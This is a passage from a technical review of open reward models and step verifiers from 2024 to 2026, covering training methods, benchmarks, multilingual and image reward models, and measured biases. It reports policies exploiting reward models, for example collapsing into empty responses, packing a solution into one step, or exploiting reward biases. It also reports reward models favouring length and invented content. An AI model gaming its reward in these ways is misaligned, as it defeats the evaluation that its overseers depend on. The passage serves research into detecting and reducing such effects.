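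The argument holds whether or not Skywork did anything wrong. Developers with public data have to compete with a score that nobody can fully audit, and the 8B model's later results show why the incentive matters. The model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it in March. In June, it averaged 85.6 on three benchmarks in *Skill-RM* (2026), just behind the 86.2 of that paper's own 27-billion-parameter judge.

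The quickest of Wang's three proposed remedies is for leaderboards to label each model as fully open, open-weights or closed. Unlike excluding suspect models, this wouldn't depend on developers disclosing what data they used. The benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), for example, excludes models known to have trained on data similar to its test set, but this rule can't catch developers who disclose nothing.

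The second remedy is to keep some test data private, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards. Users would then have to trust whoever runs the test. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) also attributes overfitting to fixed public test sets, and proposes competitions between pairs of reward models instead.

Wang's third proposal is to train the same policy separately with each reward model and rank the results. This would be harder to game but would take a lot of compute. Skywork's experiment with four reward models is a small version of this. A more convincing version would use prompts from outside Skywork's pool and include the 40M model, which has the highest benchmark scores and whose behaviour on JudgeBench is the hardest to explain.

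## 2025 to 2026: New step labels and step verifiers that reason

General language models that reasoned before answering had outperformed the published process reward models of late 2024 at finding errors on ProcessBench. From April 2025, researchers trained open reasoning models to act as process reward models that write out a check of each step. Others kept process reward models that output only a numerical score, and looked for step labels that were easier to produce or less noisy.

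### Checking each step in writing

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) began by testing reasoning models as step judges without training them further. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift the F1 score by three or four points. Many checks ended without a usable verdict because the model solved the problem from scratch or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

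The team fixed most of this with 1,000 training examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, and the team kept the ones that were short enough and matched the human label on every step, which left about 8,000 step labels. The team then fine-tuned four reasoning models on these checks, the largest in 4.5 hours on a single GPU, and called the resulting models ThinkPRM.

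In one example, ThinkPRM checks a step about the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block after a unit cube is cut from a corner. It recalculates the original area as 40, then checks whether the cut changes it. It finds that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and marks the step correct.

For comparison, the team trained scalar process reward models from the same starting models on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than these models on ProcessBench. It also scored 8 points higher on physics questions and 4.5 points higher on programming problems, although both kinds of model were trained only on maths. ThinkPRM needed so few labels partly because its starting models could already reason at length, which scalar models can't do when scoring. The fine-tuning probably taught the models mainly to complete a check and output a verdict.

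*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds code to the written check. For each step, the model writes an analysis and a short program, runs the program, and reads its output before answering "Yes" or "No". As in *Generative Verifiers*, the score is the probability of "Yes", and users can average it over several checks.

The training labels come from Monte Carlo sampling with a new rule. Zhao and colleagues compared the success rate of continuations before and after each step:

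$$P_t=\frac{\text{success rate after step }t}{\text{success rate before step }t}$$

They labelled a step correct if $P_t$ was at least 0.8. If the rate falls from 50% to 30%, $P_t$ is 0.6 and the step counts as wrong, although an ordinary hard label would mark it as correct. If the rate falls from 10% to 9%, $P_t$ is 0.9 and the step counts as correct. QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs and labelled the steps itself. The team discarded every solution on which its labels disagreed with those from $P_t$, about 51% of the data, and kept 23,000 examples.

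When the results of several checks were averaged, the 7B version beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on ProcessBench, and the 1.5B version beat GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues released their code, model and data. Khalifa and colleagues announced a release of theirs, and other teams have since tested the 14B ThinkPRM. By October 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) listed several more generative process reward models, including one for maths problems with images.

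These checks take a lot of computation because ThinkPRM usually generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution. At 3,000 tokens each, checking the 272,000 responses in the reinforcement learning run described earlier would take about 816 million tokens.

### Labels from a model's own probabilities

ThinkPRM still relied on human labels and GenPRM on known answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained step verifiers without ground truth, one version with written reasons and one with verdicts only. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) takes its training signal from the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible verdicts.

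The method puts a plus sign after each step assumed to be correct and a minus sign after the assumed first error. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigns each sign a probability, and the product of these probabilities measures how plausible that error position is. In this invented example, the most plausible first error is at step 2.

| Supposed first error | Signs | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
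| Step 1 | − | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.22 |

The researchers scored about 13 solutions together, so the signs on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. However, the joint score could be very high when every solution had the same verdict, such as no errors, so the researchers penalised batches in which more than three-quarters of the verdicts were of this kind. They then used reinforcement learning to train a scalar process reward model to predict positions with high joint scores. The finished model processes one solution at a time and needs no more compute to run than other scalar models.

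The model averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately and 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It was much closer to the Qwen model in best-of-8, at 60.1% against 60.6%, but all ten reward models in that test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

The differences were larger when the researchers trained a policy. They used PURE, which credits steps with the lowest reward, and compared three sources of reward. The table shows average accuracies on three maths tests. The supervised model had the same design and training solutions as the unsupervised one, but learned from human labels.

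| Policy | Answer checks | Unsupervised model | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 (before collapse) | collapsed too early to test |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 | collapsed too early to test |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 | 45.8 (before collapse) |

Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training on the unsupervised rewards alone without signs of over-optimisation, which Cheng and colleagues had called inevitable. To find out why, the researchers used the unsupervised model's labels to train another reward model with ordinary supervision. With this reward model, the Qwen2.5-7B policy no longer collapsed into empty responses, but it learned to put its whole solution into one long step. How a policy exploits a reward model therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. The paper describes the method in detail but does not link to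 trained weights.

### Labels from planning problems

In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) produced exact labels by using planning puzzles instead of maths problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing game Sokoban. They wrote each puzzle in PDDL, a formal language that specifies the starting state, the goal and the permitted actions. At each state, a program sampled random actions, and a planner guaranteed to find a shortest solution helped grade them.

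| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Is allowed but not on a shortest route | 0.75 |
| Is on a shortest route | 1 |

Pisano and Navigli generated 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 kinds of puzzle, using only ordinary processors. A program turns each action into an English sentence. In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner would earn a score of 0.25, because the player can't pull it out again. They released the dataset and the trained models.

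The sentences follow templates and don't read like normal reasoning, so the team mixed them with existing step data. The next table gives F1 scores before and after adding the planning data. MR-Ben tests error-finding in several subjects, but the scores in its column exclude maths.

| Other training data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
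| PRM800K, Llama-based model | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained further | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but most of it comes from the weak Math-Shepherd model. The improvements outside maths are more consistent. The augmented models also trained on more data, and a control with the same number of extra steps from another source would show how much the planning labels themselves contributed.

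### Correcting Monte Carlo labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps Monte Carlo labels and tries to remove their errors. The first correction deals with continuations that succeed only by fixing the step being labelled. A language model checks each successful continuation, and any that explicitly revises the step counts as a failure.

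The second correction uses the reward model's scores. After a round of training, the team replaced a step's label with the model's score wherever the two differed by more than a threshold. For example, a step labeled 0 that the model scored 0.9 would be relabeled 0.9. The team repeated this with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This method can also turn the model's confident mistakes into labels.

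Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. But the labels remained noisy. With the model that produced the training labels, the first correction raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%. PRM800K includes part of the MATH test set, which ProcessBench draws on. Pisano and Navigli removed those problems, but Xie and colleagues don't mention doing so when they describe the dataset. Overlap with the benchmark can't explain the improvement from 30.4, because all three sets of labels covered the same problems.

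The gains were smaller when the reward models selected answers. In best-of-8 with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%). The team published its training settings and the prompt for detecting corrections, but did not test the reward model in reinforcement learning.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also deals with mistakes that later steps repair. It estimates the chance that a step breaks sound reasoning, $\alpha_t$, and the chance that it repairs faulty reasoning, $\beta_t$. The probability $v_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

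$$v_t=v_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-v_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

For example, if $v$ is 0.46 after a doubtful step, and the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, $v$ rises to 0.87. Because each value depends on the previous one, a label on the final answer also helps train the estimates for earlier steps. The method scored 58.3 on ProcessBench with a fifth of PRM800K's human labels, 56.2 with answer labels alone, and 65.8 with both.

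### Step rewards for data-analysis agents

In April 2026, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended process reward models to agents that analyse data by writing and running code. It found that existing models missed errors that did not stop the program, as when an agent claimed to have drawn a risk zone on a map but the saved image did not show it. The models also gave low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and trying again.

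The team's 4B model, DataPRM, can run its own code on the data and use tools that read documents and images. It gives each step a score of 1 if the step is sound, 0.5 if it contains an error the agent can still correct, and 0 if the error is irrecoverable. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled more than 7,000 training examples, following instructions that included cases checked by experts. In a manual check of 100 samples, the labels were 86.0% accurate, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. The weighting counts confusing 0 with 1 as four times as serious as confusing either with 0.5. With 100 samples, the margin of error on the accuracy is about seven percentage points.

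For the main test, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters made 16 attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the chosen attempts solved.

| Method of choosing | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| The policy judging its own steps | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 34.0 | 17.9 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 34.2 | 20.5 |
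| DataPRM, 4B | 40.9 | 25.6 |

All three maths-trained models did worse than voting, including the two that write out their checks. DataPRM beat voting by about three points on DABStep and by two tasks out of 78 on ScienceAgentBench. A version of DataPRM that could not run code and used only two reward values still reached 38.9 on DABStep. Most of DataPRM's lead over GenPRM therefore seems to come from training on data analysis, although Qiu and colleagues call interaction with the data critical.

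DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens per sample, three times as many as GenPRM. The team also trained a 7B coding model with GRPO, weighting answer checks and average step rewards equally. The model solved 78.7% of DABench and 64.8% of TableBench, outperforming a version trained on answer checks alone. The project's code is public.

### Logic and science

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,595 solutions written by 15 language models to logic and science problems. Three people looked for the first error in each solution, and the team discarded solutions on which no two agreed. The table compares average F1 on this benchmark with results on ProcessBench.

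| Model | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| The same, with planning data | 73.6 | 28.8 |
| VersaPRM, 8B, trained on several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to reason first | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, prompted | 83.4 | 63.8 |

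A high score on ProcessBench did not reliably predict good performance outside maths. VersaPRM was 22 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench but almost eight points ahead on LSR-Ben. An ordinary 8B language model that reasoned before answering beat all 13 process reward models in the test. The 13 did not include ThinkPRM or GenPRM, so it is unclear whether training a reasoning model as a step verifier would help here.

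Detection rates also depended on the kind of error. The four best process reward models missed 67% of errors that came from false background knowledge, while the four best language models missed 29%. But the language models were more likely to reject a correct step before the real error.

### Where developers use step verifiers

Researchers mainly use open step verifiers to choose among finished solutions or to guide a search that drops weak partial ones. With up to 256 solutions per problem, a search guided by the unsupervised model beat majority voting by 6.9 points for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but the advantage shrank for larger policies. GenPRM can also write critiques that the policy uses to revise its solutions. After three rounds of revision, these critiques had improved answers 3.4 times as much as critiques from a general reasoning model of the same size.

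Step scores can also help produce training data. ReST-MCTS*, a 2024 method, uses them to guide a search and then trains the policy on the solutions it finds.

In reinforcement learning, developers increasingly combine step rewards with answer checks. VeriGate uses step rewards only when every sampled response to a problem is wrong, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared seven reward models combined with answer checks. GRPO with answer checks alone averaged 63.0% on six maths tests. Adding a reward model lowered that average in four of the seven cases, and adding Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised it to only 63.3%. The paper's own reward model raised it to 65.4%, but the whole gain came from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five tests, the average was 70.9% with answer checks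 alone and 70.7% with the paper's reward model added.

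## 2024 to 2026: Reward models for other languages and for images

Most open reward models were trained on English text, and the main benchmarks are in English. But developers also use these models to train policies in other languages. Policies that answer questions about images need reward models that can judge those answers. From late 2024, researchers built benchmarks and reward models for other languages and for images.

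### M-RewardBench

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the original RewardBench into 23 languages, with 2,869 pairs in each. They used Google Translate, then had people check the results and remove prompts with several translation errors or with ideas that make sense only in English. They also added 800 pairs that test whether a reward model can recognise the better of two translations.

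As a check, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish chose between the translated responses. They agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time before the team cleaned the data and 94% to 98% afterwards. The later figures are not fully independent, because the team discussed disagreements with the annotators. Many annotators had chosen helpful answers to harmful requests where the original labels favored refusals.

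All 25 models tested did worse in other languages than in English. General language models prompted to act as judges lost 3 points on average and 6 at most. Scalar reward models and DPO-trained chatbots lost more than 8 on average, and the worst of each type lost more than 13. URM, the best scalar model, averaged 76.2, ranging from 64.0 in Hebrew to 79.8 in Spanish. It lost almost 21 points in the Chat category but only 3 in Safety.

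Part of the drop comes from the translation. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system, Meta's NLLB, scores fell by another one to three points. The amount of text available in a language also mattered. Averaged over all the models, scores ranged from 62.8 in Arabic to 68.7 in Portuguese. Even Arabic has plenty of text online, so the benchmark is weak evidence about languages that have very little. The team left open whether a high score predicts a better multilingual policy.

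### mR3 and its rivals

A few developers trained judges on several languages. M-Prometheus covers six and NVIDIA's multilingual 49B judge covers 13. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) covered 72 in *mR3* and released their models, data and code.

The team started from more than three million public examples on general knowledge, maths, code, safety and human preferences. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B judged each example three times: with instructions and reasoning in English, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the example's own language. The team kept an example only if all three verdicts were right, and dropped it if the smaller gpt-oss-20B solved it in all five attempts. It then selected 100,000 of the remaining examples, favouring the harder ones, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The resulting models can compare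 two responses, grade one or give a yes-or-no verdict.

The table shows accuracy on M-RewardBench and on MM-Eval, another preference benchmark, which covers 18 languages.

| Model | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus, 14B | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 88.0 | 80.6 |
| NVIDIA's multilingual judge, 49B | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| mR3, 14B | 89.2 | 86.1 |

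Most of mR3's strength comes from Qwen3, which scored almost as well without training as a judge. The training helped the smallest model most, raising its M-RewardBench score by about three points. All mR3 models judged best when they reasoned in English, though training narrowed the gap between English and other languages.

Anugraha and colleagues also used two of the judges to label pairs for DPO. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights.

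| DPO labels | Open-ended requests, 23 languages | Knowledge, 44 languages | Competition maths, 55 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| NVIDIA's multilingual judge | 47.0 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| mR3, 14B | 45.2 | 68.8 | 65.9 |

Both judges improved the policy, but neither was better at everything. NVIDIA's judge produced the better policy for open-ended requests, even though it scored almost ten points lower than the other judge on MM-Eval.

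### English preferences in other languages

More than 95% of the preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 are in English, but the version built from Qwen3 8B still performs well in other languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tested it on M-RewardBench in *CroCo* (2026). The table compares its result with those of two other judges built from the same Qwen model.

| Model | RewardBench, English | M-RewardBench |
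|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| mR3, 8B | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 88.2 |

Skywork's model scored more than five points lower outside English, while mR3 scored two points lower. The two still scored almost the same, and Skywork's model doesn't have to write out its reasoning. Skywork's result is probably due largely to the base model, which had learned many languages before Skywork trained it on preferences. M-RewardBench is also a translation of a test on which Skywork's models already did very well, so it is not an independent check.

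Zhang and colleagues then used the model to train two multilingual chatbots, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. Each chatbot wrote 64 responses to every prompt. The researchers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, and the response scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. This avoids the very worst responses, which are too easy to tell apart from the best.

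After DPO on seven languages together, EuroLLM won 54% to 58% of comparisons with its original version, depending on the language, with a Qwen model as judge. A second judge, from Mistral, also preferred the trained EuroLLM in all seven languages, but it preferred the original aya-3B to the trained one in English and Danish. Scores on tests with fixed answers mostly changed by about a point or less. EuroLLM also improved in Irish, Welsh, Maltese and Galician when the team trained it on each separately. In a Danish-only experiment, EuroLLM hardly improved when it kept generating new responses during training. The team suspected that this let EuroLLM exploit the reward model's biases.

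DPO needs only a correct ranking of responses to the same prompt, but a filter that uses one cut-off for every language also needs scores that are comparable across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four scalar reward models, including two from Skywork's first generation, on the same content in 23 languages. The models tended to score a response higher in languages with less text online (rank correlation −0.81), so Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew scored near the top and English at the bottom.

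One example prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, Skywork's 8B model correctly preferred the response that challenges this premise. But it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a cut-off of zero would remove the English version and keep the Ukrainian one. Across the safety category, the model's accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. A single cut-off for both languages let through 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

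Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as translated by human professionals, but its creators used Google Translate, so machine translation could have contributed to the shift. Zhang and colleagues found almost no such shift in Skywork's newer model, whose average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages. However, they tested only seven western European languages, several of which, including English, French, Italian and Spanish, are near the bottom of Zhou and colleagues' ranking. A test in Hindi or Hebrew would show whether the newer model has the same fault.

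Shifts in reward scores between languages matter when researchers use the scores to measure progress. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) scores the outputs of several training methods with the same Skywork model and reports that the average for a Mistral policy in Indonesian rose from −0.037 to 0.805. Such a shift can't explain the increase, because both scores are for Indonesian. Comparing the Indonesian average with an English one would be much riskier.

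### How a reward model reads an image

A vision-language reward model starts from a language model that also accepts images. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. The model reads these vectors, then the question and the answer, and its attention layers let each word of the answer use information from any part of the image. A scalar version turns the resulting vectors into one number, as a text reward model does, while a generative version writes its judgement.

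Researchers test reward models for images mainly on two sets of preference pairs. VL-RewardBench has about 1,250 pairs, divided into general requests, hallucination (whether an answer describes things that aren't in the image) and reasoning. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Multimodal RewardBench has expert-labelled pairs on correctness, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images. Its public part contains 4,711 pairs.

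Five open models from 2025 show the main approaches:

- IXC-2.5-Reward is a scalar model trained on preferences about text, images and video.
- Skywork-VL Reward adds a scalar output layer to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Skywork trained it on about 190,000 pairs, with answers from both ordinary and reasoning models.
- MM-RLHF-Reward learned from 120,000 human comparisons, which its developers also released. It writes a critique before it scores.
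- UnifiedReward judges generated images and videos as well as answers about them, and can grade one response or compare two.
- R1-Reward reasons in writing before it picks a response, and its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. They reported improvements over earlier models of 8.4% on VL-RewardBench and 14.3% on Multimodal RewardBench.

*Learning What Matters* (2026) compares three of them on VL-RewardBench.

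| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average of the three | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 73.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 |

Skywork's model and IXC-2.5-Reward are level when the three categories count equally. When every pair counts equally, Skywork's model leads by almost seven points, because about 60% of the pairs test hallucination, where it is much stronger. IXC-2.5-Reward would be the better choice for judging general conversation. MM-RLHF-Reward did no better than guessing overall, despite its human labels and written critiques.

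### VisualPRM

VisualPRM, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, scores each step of a solution to a problem that includes an image. Its training data, VisualPRM400K, was also released and contains about 400,000 solutions with Monte Carlo step labels. Each step was labeled using 16 continuations, twice as many as in Math-Shepherd, and counted as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer.

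The extra continuations give a wrong step more chances to get a good label by luck. If each continuation has a 5% chance of succeeding, the step has a 56% chance of a good label, up from 34% with eight continuations. The reward model still raised the average accuracy of InternVL2.5-78B, a large open vision-language model, by 5.9 points over seven tests when it chose among eight solutions. Like other best-of-N results, this doesn't show how well the reward model finds wrong steps.

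### A fluent answer that misdescribes the image

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from VL-RewardBench with a photo of a dog on an orange leash beside a bench. The task is to describe the main objects in detail. Response A describes the dog, the leash, the bench and the grass. Response B is more specific but wrongly adds that the bench has the inscription "WATSON BOWL".

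Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred A in English because B had invented the inscription. Given the same photo and a French translation of the text, it preferred B and judged its identification of the inscription correct.

A judge that relied on the text alone would have good reason to choose B, because the question asks for detail and B provides more of it. Only the photo shows that the inscription is false. In the following invented example, each response gets points for its text and loses points for contradicting the image.

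| | Text | Image | Score if the image counts fully | Score if it counts one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability 0.60 in the first case and B wins with probability 0.60 in the second. Ordinary training can produce the second kind of model. If the better answer in most training pairs is also better written, the model can reduce its loss without using the image.

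Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They trained a reward model to prefer human-written captions to a language model's captions of the same images, which differed in length and style as well as accuracy. The reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and tended to select captions that mentioned more objects that weren't in the image.

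One remedy for reward models that ignore the image was to change a single fact in a caption. In a caption about two horses and a red fence, for example, the fence becomes blue, and the reward model has to score the original higher. Both versions have the same length and style, so a model that ignores the image can do little better than guess. The edits need no annotators, and a program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

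### The same images in 25 languages

To build MM-JudgeBench, Laskar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate VL-RewardBench into 24 languages and added questions about charts. They tested 22 generative judges but no scalar reward models.

GPT-5 averaged 81.3% on the translated VL-RewardBench pairs and scored within a point of that in almost every language. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8% but fell to 62.0% in Kazakh, the language with the least text available. LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained specifically to judge answers about images, averaged 49.5%. The team counted any reply its program couldn't read as wrong, so some of the weakest scores may partly reflect bad formatting.

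The choice of translator affected scores more than most changes of language did. Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1% when the team used translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The four Qwen3-VL sizes the team tested kept the same ranking, so a poor translation may still be good enough to rank models, but not to measure how much worse they perform outside English.

The team translated Multimodal RewardBench into the other languages and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the resulting 100,000 pairs. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on the translated VL-RewardBench was ten points higher than that of the original model prompted to explain its verdicts.

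### From benchmark to better captions

Li and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict usefulness. They kept Qwen3-VL's weights frozen and trained only a linear layer on their edited captions. Its input is the average of the model's vectors over the words of the answer, taken from a layer well below the top. The version built from the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 trainable weights. The largest, built from the 32-billion-parameter model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o and 73.0% for Skywork-VL Reward. The team used no human preferences for training, but used Multimodal RewardBench to choose which of the model's layers to use.

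Two versions trained on different halves of the edits scored almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3% on the categories the team considered reliable. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, a difference in spotting invented details that a developer could not have seen from the Multimodal RewardBench scores.

VL-RewardBench had reported a correlation above 0.9 between its scores and best-of-N results for generative judges. Li and colleagues found no such relation for their scalar models. The captions these models chose from sets of 16 were no more accurate than the policy's default output. Majority voting did better than the models on two sets of questions about images. The models beat voting by 7 to 11 points on harder questions that the policy often got wrong with confidence, but so did the untrained Qwen model's own probabilities.

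The team then trained the layer on the policy's own mistakes. An automatic check compared the objects in each caption with the known contents of the photo, and similar checks marked answers to questions as right or wrong. After training on 3,462 pairs made this way, the reward model chose captions that were 5.1 percentage points less likely to mention an absent object than the policy's default captions. Its VL-RewardBench score was 61.5%, lower than the 66.9% and 68.2% of the versions that had failed to improve the captions. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the measured gain applies only to the kind of error that check can detect.

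Li and colleagues also ran one round of DPO on the policy's own captions, with three ways of choosing the pairs.

| DPO pairs | Captions that mention an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6 |
| Chosen at random | 41.2 |
| Chosen by the automatic check | 41.4 |
| Chosen by the reward model trained on edited captions | 39.0 |

The reward model trained on edited captions had not helped in best-of-N, but it gave the best result here. However, random pairs produced more than half of the improvement, so most of it did not depend on a reward model.

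## 2024 to 2026: Measured biases of open reward models

A reward model can rank most benchmark pairs correctly and still score responses higher for features that have little to do with quality, such as length, formatting or a particular pronoun. Researchers measured several of these biases in open reward models between 2024 and 2026 and tried to remove them. They checked much less often whether policies trained on the scores picked up the biases.

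### Length and formatting

In *RM-Bench*, style favours the correct answer in easy comparisons, neither answer in normal ones and the wrong answer in hard ones. The accuracies below come from Liu and colleagues.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 1.28 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 1.20 |
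| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 1.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.59 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 0.41 |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same at all three levels. Skywork's 27B model scores 88.9% on the easy comparisons, 71.9% when the styles match, and 42.1% on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is better presented. The hard score is worse than chance. The model often scores the correct answer higher when the styles match, but on the hard comparisons the wrong answer's better presentation usually outweighs its error.

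The last column is a rough estimate of how much style counts. It uses the log-odds of an accuracy $p$, which are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and equal 0 at 50%. If correctness contributes $c$ and the more elaborate style contributes $s$, the log-odds are $c+s$ for easy comparisons, $c$ for normal ones and $c-s$ for hard ones, so $s$ is half the difference between easy and hard. For Skywork's 27B model, the easy and hard log-odds are 2.08 and −0.32, which gives a style effect of 1.20, larger than the 0.94 from correctness.

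By this estimate, Skywork's second-generation Llama model still rewards style considerably. Its style effect is a third smaller than the 27B model's, and its correctness effect is three times as large, at 2.94. If the disputed RM-Bench result is sound, the model's high score on hard comparisons therefore comes mostly from recognising correct answers better.

### Concrete detail and invented content

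RM-Bench doesn't test tone. The nearest evidence is in *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the mistakes of language-model judges into six types. One is favouring responses with concrete detail, such as figures, technical terms and cited authorities. Another occurs when a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text. A good response asks for the text, but judges often rate a made-up summary higher.

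The team wrote 80 test pairs in which the wrong response has the tempting feature. The table shows the number of correct choices, calculated from the published accuracies. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an 8B model, is also ArmoRM's backbone.

| Tempting feature of the wrong response | Pairs | Starling-RM-34B | FsfairX | FsfairX with OffsetBias data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 17 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
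| Concrete detail | 14 | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| Invented content for a missing text | 13 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Continues the user's text instead of following the instruction | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Answers a question inside the user's text | 12 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeats familiar knowledge | 12 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 43 | 57 | 62 |

Starling, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings, chose the better response in only two of the 17 pairs that tested for length bias. Park and colleagues suspected that this bias comes from preference datasets, because most of the chosen responses in them come from GPT-4, which tends to write long responses.

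To correct these biases, the team added training pairs in which the polished response is wrong. In about a third of the 8,504 pairs, the wrong response is GPT-4's answer to a slightly different question, and the right one is a weaker model's answer or an existing reference answer to the original question. For the others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate fault, such as a factual error or a missing part. The team discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right. To limit forgetting, it trained a new reward model on these and older pairs, then merged that model's weights with those of FsfairX.

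The new data doubled the number of correct choices on the length pairs but led to four more mistakes on familiar knowledge. FsfairX's score on RewardBench's Chat Hard category rose from 65.1 to 80.7. This gain overstates the general benefit because the team adapted the off-topic method from LLMBar, the source of most Chat Hard items. Park and colleagues warned that a set of counter-examples can introduce the opposite bias, and recommended using theirs only alongside other preference data.

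### Changes that should not matter

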